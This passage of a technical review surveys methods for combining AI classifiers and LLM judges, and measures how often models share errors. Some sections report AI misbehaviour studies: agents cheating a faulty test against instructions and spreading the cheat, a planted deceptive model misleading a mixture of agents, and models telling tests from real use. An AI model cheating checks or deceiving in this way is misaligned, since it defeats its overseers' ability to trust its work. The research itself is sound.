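The method that allows for groups of dependent classifiers had the lowest error of any combination method on all three sets, although the best single classifier did better on S2. Supplying the true accuracies made no difference to the method that assumes independence, so its disadvantage must have come from how it combined the answers, not from bad estimates of accuracy. In simulations with 20 classifiers, the grouping method was nearly optimal when the dependent group had up to six members, but it became less accurate as the group grew towards ten because it failed to recover the groups.

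*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) extends the point about known accuracies to language models that judge other models' outputs. It shows that a calculation that assumes independence can assign near-certainty to the wrong label, even when it uses the correct accuracy for every judge. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, and that twenty copies of a judge that is right 60% of the time answer yes, while one independent judge that is right 90% of the time answers no. The copies provide only as much evidence as one judge, so the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of no. Treating all 21 judges as independent would give odds of about 370 to 1 in favour of yes.

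### Logical alarms

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues take a different approach that avoids assumptions about how errors are related. They check whether all the models could possibly meet a required standard, given the answers they gave, rather than estimating accuracies. If the models couldn't all meet it, the method raises an alarm.

Suppose two AI judges mark 100 answers as right or wrong. The user requires each judge to catch more than half of the wrong answers and to pass more than half of the right ones. Judge 1 marks 80 answers as wrong, and judge 2 marks 20. Let $W$ be the unknown number of answers that are actually wrong.

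- Judge 2 caught at most 20 wrong answers, so it can meet the standard only if $W$ is below 40.
- Judge 1 passed only 20 answers, so it can meet the standard only if fewer than 40 answers are right, which means that $W$ is above 60.

No value of $W$ satisfies both conditions, so at least one judge falls short. This holds however strongly the judges' errors are correlated.

The alarm goes off only if there is a contradiction at every possible value of $W$. In an example from the 2024 paper, judge 1 marks 60 answers as wrong and judge 2 marks 20. If $W$ is 60, judge 2 must fall short of the standard. But if $W$ is 30, judge 1 could have caught all 30 wrong answers and passed 40 of the 70 right ones, while judge 2 could have caught 20 and passed all 70. Both would then meet the standard, so the alarm does not go off. With this standard, two judges set it off only if the numbers of answers they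 mark as wrong differ by at least about half the size of the test.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried the alarm on three language models that had graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. The true answers were available for checking, and 237 of the model's answers were wrong:

| Grader | Answers marked wrong | Wrong answers caught | Right answers passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
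| Claude Haiku | 146 | 57% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 89% | 48% |

Only the pair of Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo set off the alarm. Both models fell short of the standard, GPT-4 Turbo by very little. The alarm doesn't show that both did, because the same totals could arise if only one had fallen short.

After an alarm, a little outside knowledge can be enough to identify a faulty model. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as wrong, so it must fail if 54 or more were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked 47 as right, so it must fail if 94 or more were right. A user who knew only that most of the answers were wrong could be certain that Mistral Large was below standard, but not that GPT-4 Turbo was. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues mention this kind of side information as one way to supplement the alarm, and a small labelled sample could provide it.

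The alarm also works with more than two categories. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies it to two graders who each compared 25 pairs of AI responses and chose the first response, the second or a tie. One grader made these choices 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other made them 4, 18 and 3 times. According to the paper, the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46%.

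That figure appears to be wrong. Suppose the true grades were 5, 15 and 5. The first grader could have got 5 of 5, 10 of 15 and 5 of 5 right, and the second 4 of 5, 15 of 15 and 3 of 5. Both would then be right at least 60% of the time in every category. By the same arithmetic, the alarm should go off only if the user requires an accuracy above two thirds.

Comparing only the judges' totals misses some obvious conflicts. If two judges each mark 50 of 100 answers as wrong but never mark the same one, their totals match. But exactly one of them is right about each answer, so they can't both catch more than half of the wrong answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a stricter version of the alarm that catches such conflicts by comparing the judges answer by answer.

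Full agreement never sets off either version of the alarm. If two judges give the same verdict on all 100 answers, they could both be right about all of them, none of them, or any number in between. Their agreement shows only that they are equally accurate, so comparing two copies of a bad model never sets off the alarm.

Copies can also mislead someone who tries to identify the faulty model from several alarms. In the earlier example, suppose A, B and C must each be right at least 85% of the time. A and C disagree on 34% of cases, and at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 34%. The most they could add up to if both models met the standard is 30%, so the pair A–C sets off the alarm. B–C does too, but A–B doesn't. C seems to be the faulty one because it is the only model involved in both alarms, but it is actually the only model that meets the standard.

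Corrada-Emmanuel compares these alarms to smoke detectors, which don't show what is causing the problem or how to fix it. The alarms also depend on the assumption that every question has a right answer. The 25 comparisons come from a data set in which human experts agreed only about 80% of the time. When experts disagree that often, the cause of an alarm may be ambiguous questions rather than a bad judge.

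### Errors that every model shares

For judges that give scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error common to all the judges. Their proof takes one line. Write judge $j$'s score for a response as the response's true quality $q$ plus the judge's error $e_j$. Then for any amount $h$, which may differ from response to response,

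$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

The scores are the same whether the quality is $q$ or $q + h$, as long as every judge's error shifts by $-h$.

Suppose three judges give a long response 8, 9 and 7 points and a short one 5, 6 and 4. The long response may deserve 8 and the short one 5, or both may deserve 6.5, with every judge adding 1.5 points for length and subtracting 1.5 for brevity. In both cases, the second judge scores a point above the panel's average and the third a point below it. The scores show how each judge differs from the panel's average, but not whether that average is right.

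Some methods try to overcome this limit by making extra assumptions. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each judge's scores as a mixture of true quality and shared distractions, such as a liking for long answers, and separate these components without labels. Across 12 public benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. But the separation doesn't identify which component is quality. For continuous scores, Zhao and colleagues by default choose the component that accounts for the most shared variation among the judges. If length swayed the judges more than quality did, this rule would pick length. When that seems possible, they suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the component.

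Afrin and Shihab included CARE in their own test, in which five judges picked the best of 32 candidate answers to each of 120 maths problems. The chosen answer was correct 9.2% of the time with CARE and 10.0% with a plain average of the scores, a difference well within chance. None of the six rules they compared did clearly better than the plain average. The test was hard for every rule because the model that wrote the candidates rarely got a problem right.

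The alternative is to use an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. If the anchor is imperfect, its mistakes enter the calculation of every judge's error and look exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two anchors solve this if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' mistakes, but such anchors may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two AI models from different families as anchors, the anchors' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

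A guarantee also requires a lot of data. With 80 pairs of maths answers, for which the correct results were known, the safety margin in Afrin and Shihab's bound was about 0.61, while the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017. They calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

Finding only which of two models is better takes far fewer labels, especially if the user labels cases on which they disagree. When A and C disagree, C is right 79% of the time. If the user labelled ten such cases, there would be about a 96% chance that C was right on most of them, which would correct the mistaken ranking. But labelling only disagreements would never uncover an error that A, B and C all make, so the user also has to label some cases on which all the models agree.

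## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Several methods in the earlier sections fail when models make the same mistakes. Two copies of a weak model can make a better one look unreliable, and a relaxed consensus filter can follow two bad classifiers instead of a perfect one. Researchers measure how often real AI models make the same mistakes by giving many of them the same questions and comparing their errors. Nearly all of this work needs questions with known answers.

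### Measuring a shared mistake

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

Each model gets 20 questions wrong, and both are wrong on 10. Independent errors would coincide on only about 4 questions (20% of 20).

Agreement when both are wrong counts only those 10 questions. If A and B chose the same wrong option on 6 of them, agreement is 60%. If both picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time.

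Error correlation, written ρ, depends on whether the models fail on the same questions, whichever wrong options they choose. Write 1 for every question a model gets wrong and 0 for every question it gets right, and take the ordinary correlation between the two models' lists. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the error rates, and let $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ be the standard deviation of model $i$'s list. Then

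$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p_1 p_2}{s_1 s_2}$$

which is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375, for A and B. The two measures can differ completely. If A and B failed on exactly the same questions but never chose the same wrong option, ρ would be 1 and their agreement when wrong would be zero.

With true/false claims there is only one way to be wrong, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Gorbett and colleagues rearrange the formula for ρ to get the rate of false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept:

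$$\text{false agreement} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ follow from them as before. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess due to correlation. If both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.375, false agreement is 4% + 6% = 10%. False agreement can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates. It also cannot be zero if the rates add up to more than 100%, as they did for the models that leaned towards "yes". For example, if two models accept 70% and 60% of false claims, their false agreement is at least 30%.

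For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrowed a formula from survey statistics. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose average would be as noisy as the panel's. When the correlation between the models' errors is ρ = 0.375, two models count as 1.5 votes and a hundred models as 2.6. Adding more models can't raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 2.7 here.

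### Better models share more errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the answers of hundreds of language models from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

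Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have by picking wrong answers at random. Some of the matches are hard to explain. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the two.

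Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict this agreement. On the Helm leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed about 2 points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy was a much stronger predictor. If two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 13 points more agreement than for two average models. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, accuracy was the weaker predictor. The same rise in accuracy predicted about 5 points more agreement, compared with about 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared architecture.

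Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this link. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Plain agreement is misleading, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies and divides by the largest possible excess:

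$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. In the example, A and B gave the same answer on 76 questions and would match on about 65 by chance, so CAPA is about 0.31. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same options count as similar even if they choose different ones.

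Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

Similarity also distorts the grades models give one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

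Kim and colleagues showed how scores become distorted when one model acts as the judge and its answers serve as the answer key for other models. The judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. It also marks a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong, so it underrates models better than itself.

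Shared errors can do harm even when nobody combines the models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. (Good models should agree to some extent about who is unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error.)

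### What a vote is worth

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges classified the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

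Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on a task where the judges chose the likelier explanation of a short story:

| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On the first set, simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes reached about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimity was weak evidence, since the judges were wrong on 29 of the 319 pairs on which they all agreed.

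Better ways of counting the votes didn't help much. Dawid and Skene's procedure and weighting votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, since a third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most. But when Kohli let the simulated judges make more errors on disputed pairs, that explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on the first set. The judges also leaned toward "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong labels on the pairs that all nine got wrong but was the correct label for only about a sixth of all pairs.

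*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar result with newer models. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, against 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

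Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. That is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but identifying it requires labelled questions. The 15 models averaged 0.746, and the vote beat 11 of them, so a user with no labels would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Shared error is one reason the vote fell short of the best model. Another is that every vote counted equally, including those of two models that scored below 0.6.

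The paper also found that strong models grouped together regardless of vendor, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But it measured similarity by plain agreement, which is bound to be high between any two accurate models, so this is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than the 87% figure.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Error correlation describes models two at a time, and that can hide the failures that matter most to a large panel. Take two panels of three models, A, B and C, that answer four yes/no questions:

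| Question | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | A |
| 3 | A, C | B |
| 4 | A, B | C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so every ρ is zero and the formula gives three effective votes. But a majority vote gets one question right in panel 1 and three in panel 2. Someone who always knew which model to trust could get all four right in panel 1, but only three in panel 2, because every model there gets question 1 wrong.

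Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied this limit. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no rule that returns one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. This applies to votes and to routers, which send each question to the model most likely to get it right. It doesn't apply to the consensus filter, which can return an answer that no model gave. Pairwise correlations don't determine β for three or more models, as the two panels illustrate.

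Chen measured β directly, on models that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Task | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 83.6% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 82.5% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | none | 84.6% |

The format of the questions made a large difference to how often every model failed. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the answer options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. In multiple-choice form, at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly. With dozens of models and four options, at least one will usually guess right. The studies by Kim, Kohli and Manrique and their colleagues all used fixed options, so they may understate how often every model in a panel fails on open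 questions.

In mathematics, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on about 2% of questions, but they did so on 5.2%. This is probably because all the models fail a few questions for a common reason, which pairwise correlations barely capture. The counts are small, though (17 questions in mathematics and 5 in programming), and the models aren't at fault on every such question. Of the five Colombian questions that no model got right, one relied on a document that the models hadn't seen, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested legal doctrine.

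A perfect router could have raised accuracy in mathematics from 83.6% to 94.8%. Chen tried four real routers on an easier mix of questions, and they achieved at most about a tenth of the possible gain. The wording of a question gave little indication of which model would answer it correctly.

### Shared errors that contradictions reveal

All the measures so far require known answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true, and show each model the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency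 floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, and anyone can calculate it without labels. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When both models flip a pair, their answers are consistent and look exactly like agreement on the truth, so without further assumptions no label-free method can prove that shared error is higher than the floor.

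Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared models in pairs on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of pair and dataset. They took each model's verdict both from its text output and from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They used two types of probe, mass-mean and logistic, which are fitted differently.

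Before correction for models' tendency to say "yes", the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement in text outputs, depending on the dataset. A model that says "yes" too often accepts both claims of many pairs. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this tendency, the floor accounted for 30% to 78%. For the probes, it accounted for 5% to 77%. The floor therefore reveals least about models that answer consistently, because their shared errors are mostly flips. The floor is also guaranteed only when the claims are properly matched. For example, "the two numbers are equal" and "the first is larger" can both be false, so the guarantee doesn't hold for that pair.

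On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models' text outputs both accepted were false, though the provable floor was only 2% to 11%. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% of the claims both accepted were false.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two models' probes had accepted. When the training and test claims came from the same dataset, 31% to 48% of the tenth it rated most likely to be false were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. On a dataset it hadn't been trained on, it sometimes did worse than chance. Examining both models together worked no better than examining the better one alone, and a probe trained to separate true claims from false ones beat the detector.

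### Why mixing model families helped so little

A common remedy for shared error is to pair models from different companies. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this lowered the correlation between errors (ρ) but did not consistently reduce false agreement. With mass-mean probes, ρ fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families, while false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

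The rise has a simple cause. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer:

| Probe | Pairing | ρ | Overlap if errors were independent | Excess from correlation | False agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass-mean | same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
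| Mass-mean | different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The other half comes from the models' error rates, and switching model families does not reduce it. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, their false agreement is 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate with ρ still at 0.36 reduces it to 6.3%.

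When the share of "yes" answers was held equal, false agreement was 13.3% for text outputs and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The probes' errors were no less correlated than those of the text outputs, so nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy.

False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, a far wider range than across model families. Gorbett and colleagues therefore advise choosing a second model by measuring, on realistic data, its accuracy and the errors it shares with the first, not by who developed it.

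### The case for a diverse panel

Diversity can still help if the models are good enough. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models. On hard questions, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the panel's best member, because weaker models outvoted the stronger one. Chen then restricted the pool to models of similar accuracy and compared three different models with three answers from the single best one. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the repeated answers. The mixed panel scored 2.7 points higher on average and was ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

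Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, propose a way to choose such a panel from labelled data:

1. Start with the model whose answers carry the most information about the truth, which is normally the most accurate one.
2. For each remaining model, estimate how much its answers would add to what the chosen models' answers already reveal about the truth.
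3. Add the model that contributes the most, and repeat until the panel has the desired size.

The quantity in step 2 is the conditional mutual information, $I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$, where $Y$ is the true answer, $X_j$ the candidate's answer and $X_S$ the answers of the models already chosen. It is close to zero for a near-copy of a chosen model, even if the copy is accurate, and for a model that guesses at random, even if its answers are very different from the others.

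With 12 models and true/false questions from medical exams, the method's best panel had five members from four companies and an error rate of 16.3%. The five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, had an error rate of 17.0%. On general-knowledge questions, with six models, the error rate was 14.1% for the method and 14.9% for the most accurate models. A rival method that rewarded accuracy but penalised all similarity in answers did worse on the medical questions. The third model it selected was the second weakest of the twelve, with 67% accuracy.

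These gains are small, and the best single model on the medical questions had an error of about 17%. The method also needs many labelled cases, because Turkmen and colleagues combined the chosen models by looking up each pattern of answers among labelled cases, much as in Huang and Suen's table. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, which is more than the 8,000 labelled cases available. When all 13 models were used, the error on general-knowledge questions rose to about 17%.

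Turkmen and colleagues also worked out how far diversity could help in principle. In their theory, a model fails when a hidden score falls below a cut-off, and the hidden scores of any two models have correlation $r$. If every model has error rate $e$, the error of an ever larger panel approaches

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 17% at $r$ = 0.8, roughly the value for models from the same family in their tests, and 9% at $r$ = 0.4, near the low end for models from different families. So diversity could matter a good deal in a large panel of equally good models.

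The hidden correlation $r$ is usually higher than ρ for the same errors (on Chen's mathematics questions, $r$ averaged 0.78 and ρ averaged 0.53), so the two aren't directly comparable. The theory is the same kind of statistical model that underestimated how often Chen's 67 AI models all failed together. It fitted the errors of 12 AI models well, but for very large panels the true limit is probably higher than the theory predicts.

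### Errors that spread by contact

In all of these studies, the models worked separately. Models that can read one another's work can also pick up one another's faults.

Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them running on OpenAI models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. Correct code failed it, and agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

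When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that copied the idea wrote their own code, so a search for duplicated text would probably have missed the copying.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents may have taken the record both as permission to cheat and as an example of how to do it. They often mentioned the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning, and adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

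Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Nothing in these networks was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheating agents was 12% after three rounds. On the networks' second problem, every agent followed the rule.

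Models differed sharply in how often they copied an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat.

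The error correlation between models that read one another's work can therefore be much higher than the correlation measured when models work alone. A panel can avoid this increase by collecting every answer before any member sees another's, as Copilot's Council mode appears to do. This safeguard isn't available to a reviewing model that starts from another model's draft.

Contact also gives a single bad member more influence than a vote would. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a "mixture of agents", in which three models write drafts, three more read the drafts and write their own versions, and a final model combines those into one answer. The experimenters made one of the seven models deceptive, so that it argued for wrong answers. They then tried defences that use no labels. The most successful one sorted the three versions into two groups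 by meaning and discarded the smaller group before the final model saw them:

| Task | All honest | One deceptive model | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension, accuracy | 92% | 44% | 82% |
| Open questions, win rate against a reference model | 49% | 38% | 50% |

On the open questions, the deceptive model eliminated the mixture's entire benefit, since the final model alone had a win rate of 38%. The reading-comprehension result was the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found. Each of the other models had read only part of the text and the final model had read none of it, so they had little to check a false statement against. When every model except the final one had read the whole text, a single deceptive model lowered accuracy from 97% to 88%.

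The defence relies on the larger group being right, and Wolf and colleagues tested it only against one deceptive model. If two of the three versions contained the same falsehood, whether through deception or a shared error, the defence would discard the honest version.

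## Whether the guarantees hold for ensembles of AI systems

The guarantee that Biau and colleagues proved for the consensus filter doesn't require independent errors, so it can hold even though AI models often make the same mistakes. The conditions on the labelled cases are harder to meet with AI models. These cases must match the queries and stay out of the models' training data. A language model must also treat a labelled case the way it treats a real query, which wasn't a concern with regressions or decision trees.

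### Two models that share a fault

The six labelled cases from the earlier worked example show what correlation does and doesn't change. The true answer to a new query is 5.0, but models 1 and 2 share a fault, and the outputs are (9.0, 8.9, 5.2). Case G is a possible seventh case, on which the same two models failed in the same way. With ε at 0.5, the comparison is:

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Label | Models that find it close to the query |
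| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1 |
| B | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 1 |
| C | 5.1 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 0 |
| D | 9.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2 |
| E | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| F | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| G | 9.0 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3 |

The predictions depend on whether the records include G:

| Rule | Without G | With G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus filter, α = 1 | none | 5.0 |
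| Consensus filter, α = 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of the outputs | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Median of the outputs | 8.9 | 8.9 |

With G, the unanimous filter gives the right answer even though most of the panel is wrong. The shared fault is part of the pattern "about 9, about 9, about 5", and the records include the true value from the last time that pattern came up. Without G, the unanimous filter has nothing to average, so a user who checks for that can abstain. The two faulty models lead the relaxed filter to case D. Correlated errors therefore threaten the relaxed filter, which the theorem doesn't cover.

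Finding the faulty models is harder. The leave-one-out count again flags the one model that is right, since dropping model 3 raises the number of kept cases from 0 to 1 without G and from 1 to 2 with it. Overall scores don't identify the faulty models either, because the three models have similar mean squared errors over all seven cases (2.3, 2.1 and 2.2). But on case G, the only case the unanimous filter kept, models 1 and 2 missed by about 4 and model 3 by 0.1. Scoring the models only on the kept cases can thus show which of them tend to fail on queries like this one.

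### Getting labelled cases

Everything above depends on a case like G. House sales provide price labels without extra work, but for many questions put to language models, somebody has to work out the right answer.

The Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues is an example of the work involved. Its 1,042 questions came from a project team and from five workshops with 49 participants, held between November 2025 and March 2026. Three specialist evaluators reviewed the questions, and the team edited 93% of them at least once. One faulty question still got through, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The filter treats every label as correct, so errors like this carry over into its predictions.

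Three models that answer yes or no can produce only 8 patterns of answers, so a thousand cases give an average of 125 cases per pattern. With ten models, there are 1,024 possible patterns, and the average drops to about one.

### Labelled cases that differ from the queries

Public benchmarks are the obvious source of ready-made labels. If benchmark questions and real queries came from the same distribution, nobody could tell them apart better than by guessing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model did best within each of three companies' model families.

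Some of this has nothing to do with the questions, because the models also read the answers in the transcripts, and the identity of the model that wrote them explained 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. The tests also consisted mostly of short questions, while the real transcripts included many long coding sessions. The result shows that common benchmarks are a poor match for ordinary use, but it doesn't show that every labelled sample would be.

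A mismatch isn't always harmful. The filter estimates the average true answer for each prediction vector, so its estimates remain valid if some vectors become more common in use but the average for each stays the same. A different share of true claims is enough to change those averages and make the estimates wrong.

A filter built on labelled cases can be unreliable if true claims are less common in real use. For example, if three models each classify 80% of claims correctly, with independent errors, and half of the labelled cases are true, then 80% of the labelled cases where two models output "true" and one outputs "false" are true. The filter therefore returns "true" for that pattern. If only 10% of claims in real use are true, only 31% of claims with that pattern are true, and the filter is wrong on the other 69%. Turkmen and colleagues made half of their cases true by pairing each exam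 question once with its right answer and once with a wrong one. That suits an experiment, but a filter built on those cases would still apply the 50% rate in real use.

### Labelled cases that the models have memorised

Many public test questions are in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models before any fine-tuning) a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and let them keep writing. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

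The paper then recomputed the scores on 20 benchmarks with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The correction is strict, since a model might have solved some of those questions anyway. But the check counted only word-for-word matches, so it would miss looser forms of memorisation.

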